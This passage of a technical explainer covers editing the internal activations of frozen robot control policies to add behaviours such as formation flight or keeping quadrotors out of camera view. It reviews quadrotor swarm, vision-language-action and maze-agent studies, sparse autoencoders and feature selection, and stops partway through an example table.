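# Adding New Behaviours to a Frozen Robot Policy by Editing Its Activations

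## What a frozen policy is and what it means to edit its activations

A robot policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a set of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. This resulting list is the layer's activation at that moment. Training sets the weights, and the policy is frozen once engineers stop changing them. After that, its behaviour changes only if its inputs change or if something alters the computation between input and output.

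In activation editing, a program intercepts one layer's activation while the robot runs, changes some of the numbers, and lets the remaining layers compute the action as usual. This can give a robot already in service a requirement that its training left out, such as keeping formation or staying out of a camera's view. The usual alternative is finetuning, which trains the weights further and can damage skills the network already had (catastrophic forgetting).

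### How training gives a policy its aims

Most robot policies are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, a program scores every step of a trial with a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In imitation learning, the algorithm instead adjusts the weights until the network's output matches what a human operator or another controller did in the same situation. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take images and a verbal instruction, are mostly trained by imitation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), developers usually take a model pretrained on images and text and finetune it to reproduce the control actions in recorded expert trajectories. The reward, or the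 set of demonstrations, is the policy's training objective.

An aim missing from that objective normally doesn't affect the behaviour, because the algorithm changes a weight only when the change improves the score or the match. If two flights earn the same reward, training favours neither, even if one passes slowly in front of a surveillance camera. However, a policy can learn an unrewarded aim if it coincided with a rewarded one throughout training, as happened with a maze-running agent that researchers analysed in 2023.

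### The quadrotor policy

One example is a policy for quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. In *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation. In their standard setting, eight robots fly in a room 10 m long, wide and high, where floor-to-ceiling obstacles occupy a fifth of the 64 one-metre cells in the middle. Each robot runs its own copy of the same network and has to reach a goal position without hitting anything.

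Each copy takes forty numbers as input. Nineteen describe the robot's position relative to its goal, its velocity, orientation and rate of turning, and its altitude. Twelve give the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours. The last nine are distances to the closest obstacle, measured from each point in a 3 by 3 grid around the robot, with the points 10 cm apart. Three small networks turn these groups into three separate codes. An attention module, which computes how much weight to give each input, then adjusts the neighbour and obstacle codes relative to each other. The network joins the three codes into one activation, and further layers turn it into four numbers between 0 and 1, one thrust level per rotor. In the copy that later researchers froze and edited, the joined activation has 30 numbers. This is consistent with three codes of ten numbers each, the size Huang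 and colleagues chose for a version small enough (1,820 parameters) to run on board a Crazyflie, a quadrotor about 10 cm across.

At each step a robot's reward is, with the weights a to e all positive:

r = −a‖p‖ − b·(obstacle hit) − c·(robot hit) − e·Σⱼ max(1 − ‖pⱼ‖/d, 0) + r_control

Here p is the robot's position relative to its goal, so the first term penalises distance from the goal. The two "hit" terms equal 1 when a collision begins and 0 otherwise. The sum penalises coming within a distance d of neighbour j, whose relative position is pⱼ. The control term penalises hitting the floor, spinning and heavy use of thrust, and rewards staying upright. Because collisions take up only a step or two of a 1,500-step episode, Huang and colleagues also saved the state 1.5 seconds before each collision and restarted some training episodes from there. In simulation, the full-size network brought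 97% of robots to their goals without a collision, and the small version brought 88%.

Some changes of behaviour need no editing because they only require changing something already in the policy's input, such as the goal. Huang and colleagues moved the goal along a curve, or swapped goals between robots in mid-flight. Neither had occurred in training, but the success rates were still 0.83 and 0.85. Surveillance cameras, by contrast, appear in no term of the reward. They also appear in none of the forty input numbers, so the policy produces exactly the same thrusts in two rooms that differ only in where the cameras hang.

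### Splitting the network at the edit

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, took this policy, froze it and steered it towards aims of that kind. Their notation is simple. Pick a layer and call everything up to it F and everything after it G. For an observation o, the activation x and the action u are then

x = F(o), u = G(x).

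An edit computes a new activation x' and replaces x with it, so the robot carries out u = G(x'). The weights of F and G do not change. For the quadrotor, F consists of the three encoders and the attention module, x is the list of 30 numbers, and G is everything that turns x into thrusts.

Every action still comes from G, which has already learned to balance four rotors, so whatever computes the edit does not have to learn this. It also means that an edit can only produce actions that G gives for some activation. G was trained on the activations that F produces. If an edit supplies a very different x', G will still return thrusts, but no training shaped that response.

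The edit can also depend on information that F never received. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, a second small network, the steering policy, chooses the edit at each step. For the camera task, its inputs include the distances to the watched zones, so the camera's position affects the rotors through x' even though the frozen network has no input for it.

### Closed loops, and why a robot is not a chatbot

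A robot's action changes what it observes next. The thrusts at one step move the quadrotor, and its new position enters F at the next step, forming a closed loop. An edit therefore affects the robot directly through G and indirectly through every later observation. Suppose an edit tilts a quadrotor, adding 0.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If nothing opposed it, the robot would be 5 cm off its line after one second and 1.25 m off after five. In practice, the growing distance from the goal enters F, and the frozen layers produce thrusts that pull the robot back. The same edit can fade to nothing or build up into a crash, depending on how its push and the policy's correction combine.

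Text generation has a loop too, since a language model reads its own earlier words. But words have no momentum, and a user can discard a bad paragraph. A robot's situation also changes in ways that make a helpful edit harmful. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm putting a mug into a microwave. An edit that keeps the arm high is harmless while the arm carries the mug across the table, but drives it into the top of the microwave at the end.

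They also measured how the edits affected task success. Their unedited VLA succeeded 71.37% of the time on four suites of simulated manipulation tasks. Holding ten chosen neurons at a large constant value throughout each task reduced success to 27.37% when the edit was meant to raise the arm and to 1.8% when it was meant to speed it up. A feedback controller that readjusted the strength of the edit at every step kept success at 71% and 72.5%, respectively. These results are good evidence against strong constant edits but weaker evidence for feedback. The controller seems to have preserved success partly by steering very little, since the arm's average height under it stayed within half a centimetre of the unedited arm's in all four suites.

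### From language models to robots

The technique comes from work on language models. Researchers had been perturbing the activations of these models since about 2020, usually with a separate optimisation for each new effect. In August 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues published Activation Addition, a method that needs much less computation, which they later expanded in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025). They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activation at one layer for each, and subtract one from the other. They then multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activation while the model responds to a different prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an older model, raised the share of continuations that turned to weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

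Several of the same people tried the idea on a maze-solving agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that others had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the empty corner, even though the corner itself had never carried a reward. In about 5,000 mazes, three distances measured on the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

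About halfway through this network, the activation consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues found eleven grids whose high values marked the cheese's location. To test whether these grids affected the agent's choices, they replaced them with the same grids recorded in a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They also set a single number in one of the grids to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding spot in the maze instead of to the cheese.

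The edit often steered the agent to the chosen target, but by no means always. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were hard to reach. Editing all eleven grids raised the average probability of a step along the direct path to the target only a little, from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also represent the cheese's location in other ways that nobody had found. Subtracting a "cheese" vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did nothing. A "top-right corner" vector had an effect when added but not when subtracted.

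Work on robots followed in 2025. In August, Häon and colleagues steered two VLAs by overriding neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "up". In September, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) edited the quadrotor policy to make it safer, in *Latent Activation Editing*. The camera experiment, by largely the same group, dates from June 2026.

### Improving, choosing, adding

These experiments ask rather different things of an edit, and success at one of them says little about the others.

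The least ambitious use of activation editing is to improve a behaviour that training already rewarded. *Latent Activation Editing* does this for quadrotors whose training reward penalised collisions. The edit strengthens the network's internal signs of danger so that the robots swerve earlier. In 2,600 simulated set-ups, chosen because the unedited policy crashed at least once in each, collisions fell from 5,623 to 583. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) is another example. It compares activations from a VLA's successful and failed attempts at a task, then uses the comparison to damp some parts of the activation and let others pass.

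Other edits choose among behaviours that the policy already shows. Häon and colleagues trained a robot arm on 75 unlabelled demonstrations of moving a toy penguin, some along a high path and some along a low one. Activating the neurons for "low" then produced the lowest paths, but activating those for "high" made little difference. The maze edit also belongs in this group, because the agent already went to the cheese and the edit only changed which location it treated as the cheese. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) worked with policies that could grasp and place well enough but kept reaching for the wrong object. Pushing the internal representation of the planned movement towards the right one raised the score on a real arm from 32% to 79%. They state that the method reuses motions the policy already has and adds no new ones.

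The third request is to add an aim that was not in the training objective. In this report, "novel behaviour" means behaviour that serves such an aim. Three tasks in the 2026 quadrotor experiment qualify: following a prescribed velocity, flying in a square formation and avoiding cameras. The first two are closer to the training because velocity and the positions of neighbours are among the forty inputs, so the activation already contains much of the information these tasks need. Camera avoidance is further from the training because cameras are not represented in the reward, the inputs or the activation.

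An edit may not be able to add a new behaviour at all, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* expresses doubt that the technique can teach a model a new skill. But the paper also suggests how an edit might combine skills the model already has. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but no prompt that brings out both, because its training never showed them together. An edit might activate both at once. Camera avoidance looks like a similar case, since flying around a watched zone takes the same turning and braking as flying around a pillar, and only the reason for doing it is new. Hovering upside down, which the reward discouraged at every step of training, would require a new movement as well as a new aim.

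## Deciding whether the missing behaviour can be reached by editing

A quadrotor may fly through a camera's view because its training never favoured staying out of view, because its inputs don't show where the camera is, or because its network cannot produce the turns and changes of speed that a detour takes. An activation edit can supply the aim of staying out of view. It can also supply the camera's position if the program that computes the edit has access to it. But it cannot produce an action that the frozen layers after the edit are unable to output. Finding out what is missing should come first, because it takes little work compared with training a steering policy.

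### Aim, information and motor skill

Aims and information are easy to confuse because one steering policy often supplies both. In their experiments, Das and colleagues set the aim through the reward that trains the steering policy, and supply the information through inputs that only the steering policy receives. To follow a prescribed velocity, it receives the difference between that velocity and the robot's own. To fly in a square with three teammates, it receives the square's side length and the relative positions and velocities of all three, whereas the frozen policy observes only its two nearest neighbours, whichever group they belong to. To avoid cameras, it receives the distance to the edge of the nearest watched zone from each point in a 3 by 3 grid around the robot, with negative values for points inside the zone.

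Sometimes a policy has the skill and lacks only the information it needs to use it. The policies that Gökmen and colleagues steered had the skill, and their instructions named the right object, but they did not reliably work out where to reach, so the researchers supplied a position. On the real arm, a person clicks on the object in the camera image or a vision-language model points to it, and the camera's calibration turns the selected pixel into a point in space.

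Steering can lower a policy's success rate when it supplies information the policy doesn't need. In simulated tasks where the objects had swapped places, steering that supplied a position raised one policy's success rate from 26.6% to 45.6%. In tasks where only the wording of the instruction had changed, the policy already succeeded 96.4% of the time without steering, and steering reduced this to 84.1%, even though the position it supplied was correct.

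| Behaviour wanted | Aim | Information | Motor skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the object that the instruction names | Present | Object's position not reliably found | Present |
| Following a prescribed velocity | Missing | Prescribed velocity missing | Probably present |
| Flying in a square of four | Missing | Partly missing | Probably present |
| Staying out of cameras' view | Missing | Missing | Probably present |
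| Flattening a bent banknote before sliding it into a wallet | Present only as part of a larger task | Partly hidden from the robot's cameras | Missing |

### What the frozen layers allow

With F before the edit and G after it, the actions within reach are

R = {G(x') : x' is an activation that the edit can produce}.

If the edit can produce any activation, R is the whole range of G. In practice, R is smaller. Das and colleagues, for example, use affine edits that multiply a feature of the activation by a gain between 0.5 and 10 and add an offset between −0.1 and 0.1.

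R can still extend beyond the policy's behavioural support, which is the range of actions and movement patterns that the unedited policy produces with non-negligible probability. An edit may insert an activation that F never produces, and G may then return an action that the robot has never carried out, though not necessarily a useful one.

Suppose, for example, that a robot moves on a plane and its activation x has two numbers. G multiplies x by a 2 by 2 matrix of weights W, so u = Wx. The two numbers in u are the robot's forward and leftward speeds, in metres per second. The goal is straight ahead, and F produces x = (1, 0).

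If W is the identity, which leaves x unchanged, the robot drives straight ahead at 1 m/s. Adding (−0.4, +0.8) to the activation gives x' = (0.6, 0.8), so u = (0.6, 0.8). The speed is still 1 m/s, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but the robot now heads about 53 degrees to the left.

If the second row of W is set to zero, the same edit gives u = (0.6, 0), so the robot only slows down. No edit can move it sideways, because its sideways speed is 0·x'₁ + 0·x'₂, which is zero for every x'. Making it move sideways would require changing the weights.

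The same robot also shows why information matters. Suppose W is the identity again and a camera stands 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right, with a view of 2.5 m in every direction. Driving straight on would take the robot within 2 m of the camera, inside its view. The edit (−0.4, +0.8) sends the robot left and keeps it at least 3.6 m away. But if the camera is 2 m to the left instead, the same edit takes the robot within 1.2 m of it, closer than it would get with no edit.

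A steering policy that received only x could not correct this, because x is (1, 0) in both cases and so the edit would be the same. If it also receives the camera's side, as s = +1 for right and s = −1 for left, it can apply the edit (−0.4, 0.8s) and keep the robot 3.6 m away from either camera. Das and colleagues left two existing editing methods out of their camera test for much the same reason. One adds a constant, and the other computes its edit from the activation, which does not represent cameras.

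The quadrotor's G is not a simple multiplication, but a similar check works for small edits. Near a given activation,

G(x + δ) ≈ G(x) + Jδ,

where J is a table with 4 rows and 30 columns that gives the change in each thrust per unit change in each number of the activation. If the four rows are linearly independent, small edits can adjust the four thrusts independently of one another. If they are not, some combination of thrusts is out of reach at that moment. J is cheap to compute, but it changes during the flight and applies only to small edits.

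For larger edits, an engineer can feed many different activations into G and record the resulting thrusts. This can show that an action is reachable but not that it is unreachable, because the right activation may not have been tried. Set propagation could show that an action is unreachable. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze a policy's visual encoder and represent a whole set of possible activations as a zonotope, a many-sided shape that is easy to compute with. They pass this shape through the remaining layers to obtain a region that encloses the resulting actions. They do this to limit how much a shifted camera can change a robot's actions, but the same calculation could test edits. No edit in the set could produce an action outside the region, though an action inside it might still be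 unreachable.

### What learned offsets can do in a random network

One theorem seems to suggest that frozen weights hardly limit a network at all. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks whose weights are random and stay that way. Training changes only the biases, the constants that the network adds to each unit's input. Learning a bias therefore amounts to learning a constant activation edit. With one layer of m hidden units, the output for an input o is

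y(o) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·o + bᵢ).

The weights wᵢ and aᵢ are random and frozen, training sets the biases bᵢ, and φ is a function such as max(0, ·), which outputs zero for every negative input. The theorem covers any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error ε above zero and any failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there is a width m at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of biases brings the network within ε of that function on the whole set.

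The proof has four steps:

1. By an older theorem, a small network of n units approximates the function if training can set all of its weights and biases.
2. A group of n random units has a tiny chance of having almost the same weights and biases as the small network.
3. With enough random units, a near copy of the small network is almost certain to be among them.
4. Setting the biases of all the other units very low makes those units output zero, which leaves only the copy.

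The biases here only have to switch units off, because a subnetwork that computes the function is already present by chance. The layer must be extremely wide for this to be likely. Every parameter in a group of units must land close to its target, so the chance of a match falls exponentially with the number of parameters. Williams and colleagues calculate the bound for a small network with one input, three hidden units and one output, which has nine parameters. For an error of 0.05 per parameter and a 10% chance of failure, the bound requires 8.34 × 10¹² random units, which implies that about one group in 1.2 trillion matches. They present the result as an existence proof and warn that it greatly overestimates the width needed in practice.

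Far smaller networks were enough in experiments. A recurrent network (one that feeds its activation back into itself) with 1,024 units and random weights learned to move a simulated arm to six targets with only its biases trained. It needed about 10,000 rounds of training, compared with about 1,000 for a fully trained network with the same number of adjustable parameters. But the frozen weights limited what biases could do at a given width. A network of 675 units failed to learn a particular oscillation when its random weights were too small. When networks were trained to predict a chaotic system, training became unstable below 64 units.

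The quadrotor's edited layer has 30 numbers, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. Its weights are also trained rather than random, so they may contain much more useful structure, or they may be insensitive to exactly the activation changes that the new behaviour needs.

Unlike learned biases, which stay constant throughout a task, a steering policy can respond to extra inputs. If G can output every combination of thrusts, a steering policy with the right inputs could in principle produce any flight that the robot's body allows, by picking an activation that gives the right thrusts at each step. However, the steering policy would then be controlling the whole flight, so there would be little point in keeping the frozen policy.

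Training may also fail to find an edit that exists. In the formation task, 12.7% of robots reached their goals safely when Das and colleagues let the steering policy edit all 30 numbers directly, compared with 99.4% when it edited a small set of selected features.

### Designing a policy so that every action stays reachable

Engineers who expect to steer a policy later can design it so that every action is reachable. Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, build policies whose actions come from an invertible function, a = f(h; s), where s is the robot's state and h is a hidden vector with as many numbers as the action. In any state, exactly one h produces a given action a, and it is h = f⁻¹(a; s). A second policy can therefore choose h instead of the action and still produce every action, although the frozen function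 affects how easily training finds each one.

In an experiment on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a policy first learned to move as fast as possible in any direction, in an environment without walls. It was then frozen, and a second policy trained on top of it learned to reach a goal in a simple maze, with a reward only for arriving. The second policy could reuse the walking, but it had to learn about the walls and the goal. A single network trained from scratch on the same reward failed to learn the task. The next best method, which finetuned the pretrained policy with an extra reward for movement, stopped more than four times as far from the goal as the combined policy.

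Editing can work even if the function from activations to thrusts isn't invertible. A function that turns 30 activations into 4 thrusts can't be invertible, because many sets of activations must give the same thrusts, but it may still be able to produce every combination of thrusts. Haarnoja and colleagues guarantee this by design, but for an existing policy someone has to check whether it holds.

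The guarantee also has a drawback, because a second policy that can undo anything the frozen one does can also undo the skills that keep the robot upright. A limited range of actions makes some new behaviours impossible, but it can also rule out some dangerous actions.

### Does an edit create behaviour or select it?

Researchers who steer frozen policies seem to disagree about what an edit can add. Das and colleagues describe "entirely new behavior" in the abstract of their camera paper, but in the conclusion they refer more carefully to objectives that "were not the primary objective of, or were absent from" the original training.

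Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, also train a small network to alter the internal code of a frozen policy, but they say their method is not designed to produce behaviours the policy lacks. In one of their tasks, two robot arms pick up four banknotes, open a wallet and slide the notes inside. The notes sometimes bend, and the policy has no movement for flattening them. According to the paper, adding that movement requires collecting new demonstrations and updating the policy itself.

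Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish new aims from new skills. Das and colleagues use "new" for behaviour that serves a new purpose, such as avoiding a camera, while Yu and colleagues are concerned with movements the policy has never learned, such as flattening banknotes. Yu and colleagues also expect steering to change which movements a policy selects, when it uses them and how it combines them, and flying around a camera could well be an example.

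Camera avoidance plausibly uses only manoeuvres that the frozen policy already flew, but the available results don't establish this. Das and colleagues measured how long the cameras could see the robots, how often the robots crashed and whether they arrived, but not which manoeuvres they used. Since a gain can multiply a feature by up to ten, some edited activations may be quite unlike anything F produces.

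Evidence from Yu and colleagues is also suggestive. They plotted actions from before and after steering on a two-dimensional map, found that the two clouds largely overlapped, and concluded that steering mostly changes which action goes with which situation. However, the map reduces each action from dozens of numbers to two, so it can hide new actions. Their results do show that large edits are risky. At the same stage of training, a policy with moderate edits succeeded 56% of the time, and one with edits two and a half times as large never succeeded.

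Gökmen and colleagues offer a proof that their steering invents no motions. Their policies use flow matching: they start from random noise and turn it in small steps into a chunk, a short sequence of commands. The edit adds an offset at each of these steps. If p(a) is the probability density of a chunk a without the edit, then its density with the edit is

p(a)·f(a),

where f(a) is finite. A chunk with zero probability therefore keeps zero probability. The proof assumes a continuous flow and an edit whose strength doesn't depend on the starting noise. The samplers that they actually run take a limited number of steps, and their most successful variant does adjust the strength to the noise, so the proof covers neither. Their numerical checks nevertheless agreed closely with the formula.

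Even where the proof applies, it rules out very little, because the starting noise can take any value and a smooth, invertible flow normally gives every possible chunk a nonzero probability density. The size of the change in density therefore matters more than whether a chunk is possible at all. In tests of one policy on four simulated tasks, steering typically changed a chunk's density by a factor of about e¹⁶⁷⁵, a number with more than 700 digits. For practical purposes, the unedited policy would never have produced the steered actions in those situations.

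These actions can count as existing skills only if the policy makes similar movements in other situations. In a simplified two-dimensional test, the policy almost never reached for the farther of two objects, although it had reached for objects in the same place in other training scenes. What a policy is likely to do in the current situation is therefore a poor guide to its behavioural support, which has to include what it does across many situations.

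Edits can also push movements away from the demonstrations. Gökmen and colleagues penalise changes that do not resemble demonstrated actions while learning their offsets. In the simpler of their two steering variants, the predicted gripper paths were 5.8 times as rough as the unedited policy's with this penalty and 14 times as rough without it.

The two sides also differ in how finely an edit can control the robot. On the real quadrotors, the steering policy chooses a new edit 100 times a second, and each edit affects only four thrusts, so it can put together sequences that the frozen policy never flew. In the banknote task, a single edit of 32 numbers influences the next 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds of movement. Each step has 16 numbers, so the whole sequence is a point in a 384-dimensional space. For a given starting noise, edits can reach at most a 32-dimensional surface within that space,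 and a sequence that flattens a banknote could easily lie outside it.

Whether a skill is missing is partly a matter of degree. The frozen policy may be able to produce each of the arm positions needed to flatten a banknote separately. A steering policy with fine enough control might learn to put them in the right order, but it would have to learn nearly all of the movement itself. Editing is most useful when the frozen policy already supplies most of the movement.

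### Questions to ask before starting

1. Could any controller make this robot do it? Hovering upside down fails here. The quadrotor's rotors cannot push in reverse, so if it were upside down, they would drive it towards the floor.

2. Has the frozen policy ever made the necessary movement, for any reason? Recorded runs from other situations may contain it. An engineer can also try to provoke it, for example by giving the quadrotor false obstacle distances, as if a pillar stood where the camera is watching. If the robot flies around the imaginary pillar, it has the skill, and changing the input may even make an edit unnecessary. Repeating the original situation is a weaker test. In one scene, the policy of Gökmen and colleagues picked up the wrong object in all 32 attempts, yet steering brought it to the right one in 26 of 32.

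3. Can the layers after the edit output the actions that the behaviour needs? Calculating J and trying a range of edits will often give an early indication. The test should use activations from the situations in which the robot will need the behaviour, because the effect of an edit depends on the activation it starts from.

4. Does the steering policy receive everything it needs to choose the right action? A useful test is to look for two situations that call for different actions but produce the same activation. If there are any, the steering policy needs an additional input, and the robot must be able to obtain it during normal use.

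5. How often can the edit change? If one edit determines a whole second of movement, the frozen policy has to supply a suitable movement for that second. If the edit changes at every step, the steering policy can build more of the movement itself, but it also has more to learn.

6. If the movement is missing, where will it come from? It may take new demonstrations, or further training with a reward for that movement. Steering can then start from a policy that has the skill.

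## Choosing the layer and the features to edit

To edit an activation, a program must read it while the robot runs and write a changed version back. This requires the network's weights and a description of its layers. A policy available only as a remote service, which takes in observations and returns actions, does not give that access.

The engineer then has to choose a layer and decide what the edit may change there. On the quadrotors, one poor choice caused twelve times as many collisions as making no edit.

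### Which layer

The quadrotor network joins its codes for the robot's own state, the neighbours and the obstacles into a list of 30 numbers. The next layers turn this into a second list of 30 numbers, from which the output layer computes the thrusts.

Das and colleagues (2026) edited the joined list because it is the earliest activation that combines information about the robot, its neighbours and the obstacles. It is also the last one in which these parts are easy to tell apart, since every number in the second list can depend on all three codes. In the network Huang and colleagues designed, the code for the robot's own state bypasses the attention module and occupies fixed positions in the joined list, so an edit can leave it unchanged.

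The 2026 study used the same layer for every editing method, so it does not show whether another layer would have worked better. The evidence on layer choice comes from the group's 2025 study, which edited the same policy to prevent collisions.

### Exaggerating danger to prevent crashes

In the 2025 study, if a quadrotor is about to crash, the program replaces the network's current activation with the one it would normally compute a moment later, when the quadrotor is closer to crashing. The frozen layers then respond as if the obstacle were nearer, and the quadrotor swerves sooner.

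Das and colleagues first recorded activations from many simulated flights and labelled each activation unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps (2.5 seconds at the real robots' rate of 100 steps per second). They then trained a small classifier to predict this label from the activation alone, and it was right about 98% of the time.

They then trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that carries a memory from one step to the next, on the stretches of flight before collisions. The GRU receives the last three activations and predicts the activation ten steps later, or the one at impact if that comes first. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded activations.

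In flight, the classifier checks every activation. Once it labels three in a row unsafe, the GRU's prediction replaces the current activation. As soon as the classifier labels an activation safe, the edits stop and the count resets.

For the test on 2,600 set-ups that had made the unedited policy crash, the researchers removed all randomness from the simulator, so that a flight with edits was identical to the original until the first edit. They also tried several other ways of replacing an unsafe activation:

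| Edit | Collisions | Set-ups without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 |
| Activation predicted by a GRU | 583 | 2,175 |
| Activation predicted by a transformer | 612 | 2,062 |
| Most similar stored activation from before a crash | 2,678 | 1,307 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features changed | 2,896 | 1,320 |
| Activation compressed with Barlow Twins | 3,355 | 919 |
| Activation compressed with UMAP | 3,766 | 491 |
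| Activation compressed and rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder | 37,749 | 215 |

The GRU's edits prevented about 90% of the collisions, though some of that reduction may come simply from disturbing flights that were chosen because they crashed. Barlow Twins and UMAP, general compression methods that do not predict danger, still prevented 40% and 33%. The GRU did far better than either, and the pattern was similar when the randomness was put back and the results were averaged over ten runs.

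The share of robots that reached their goals without a collision rose much less, from 58% to 64%. Since 84% of the set-ups had no collision, at least about a fifth of the robots must have avoided crashing but did not reach their goals.

The GRU result depended heavily on which numbers the program replaced. The successful version replaced only the neighbour and obstacle codes. When the program also replaced the robot's own code, collisions rose to 67,951 and only 128 set-ups had none. Replacing the whole second list, one layer later, was even worse. Das and colleagues concluded that edits must preserve the information about the robot's own motion. A quadrotor has to correct its tilt continually, and a network given a predicted tilt instead of the real one will correct the wrong error.

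With a warning period of 50 steps instead of 250, the edits came too late for many robots and 1,124 collisions remained. Varying the period between 150 and 300 steps made little difference. Predicting ten steps ahead gave the best result, but predicting thirty steps ahead led to 60,547 collisions. The researchers think this happens because distant predictions drift away from anything the policy would really compute, and the frozen layers were never trained on such activations.

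The classifier and the GRU together have fewer than 10,000 parameters and add less than a millisecond per step. They also ran on board four real Crazyflies, which crossed paths among obstacles and avoided the collisions that occurred with the unedited policy in the same demonstrations.

This method needs recorded examples of the situation that the edit should exaggerate, which a flight towards a pillar provides but a flight towards a camera does not. For a novel behaviour, the steering policy must find useful edits by trial and error, so it needs a manageable set of things to change.

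### Rewriting the activation as features

One drawback of using the 30 numbers themselves as features is that a single number in an activation rarely has a single meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over several numbers, and each number mixes parts of several quantities.

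A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z, the code, in which most entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction dⱼ per feature, multiplied by that feature's strength:

x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where c is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

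‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The SAE is trained on recorded activations alone, without labels.

An example shows how the penalty produces useful features. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), c is zero, and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both rebuild the activation perfectly, but their strengths add up to 1.4 and 1, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.14 and 0.10. If the policy often produces activations along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to give that pattern its own feature. The directions all have length 1 here, as they do for Ahmed and colleagues. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

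Adding 0.1 to feature j changes the activation by 0.1·dⱼ, so several of the 30 numbers move together in a pattern learned from the policy's own activations. This is probably less disruptive than moving the numbers independently.

Replacing the activation x with an SAE's reconstruction x̂ can also make the policy worse before anyone edits a feature, because x̂ is not exactly x. The ordinary autoencoder in the table above, which was trained only to reconstruct the activation, with no sparsity penalty, caused 37,749 collisions. On the quadrotors, using the 2026 SAE's reconstruction hardly changed the behaviour.

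Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to whether a layer is suitable. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of OpenVLA, a large policy that chooses each part of an action from 256 discrete values. At layer 16, the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet replacing the activations with its output reduced task success from 68% to zero. At layer 31, the last one they tried, success was 34.8%, so they did their editing there. Another VLA, π0.5, outputs continuous actions and kept at least 95% success at every layer they tested. Jin and colleagues therefore choose a layer by running the robot with the SAE inserted. They also found they could limit the damage by leaving the activation x in place and adding only the difference that the edit makes to the SAE's output.

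In large policies, the layer also affects what kind of change an edit makes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes three ways to make a VLA reach for an object other than the one in its instruction. Editing the noun in the instruction at an early layer changed what the robot was looking for. Editing the image patches at a middle layer changed where it perceived the objects, and editing the activation from which a late layer reads out the action changed the target position. For that last edit, changing a single feature worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation.

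Comparing many sites by running the robot with an edit at each one takes many trials. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a simple classifier at each site to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Within each layer, they edit the position where the classifier does best on attempts it was not trained on. They warn, however, that a direction that predicts failure may not cause it.

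### Ranking the features

An SAE produces many features, and the steering policy should control only a few. In 2026, Das and colleagues chose them by correlation. For each target behaviour, they picked a quantity that they could measure in recorded flights, such as a component of the robot's velocity. They divided the flights into several groups, or splits, and in each split s computed the correlation ρ between the strength of feature j and that quantity. The feature's score is

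Sⱼ = mean over s of |ρⱼ,ₛ| − standard deviation over s of |ρⱼ,ₛ|.

The steering policy can edit only the features with the highest scores. Subtracting the standard deviation favours features with similar correlations in every split. This helps because a high correlation in only some of the flights may be a coincidence or depend on how those flights were set up.

Here are four invented features, with their correlations with sideways speed in four splits:

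| Feature | Correlations | Mean of \|ρ\| | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.586 |
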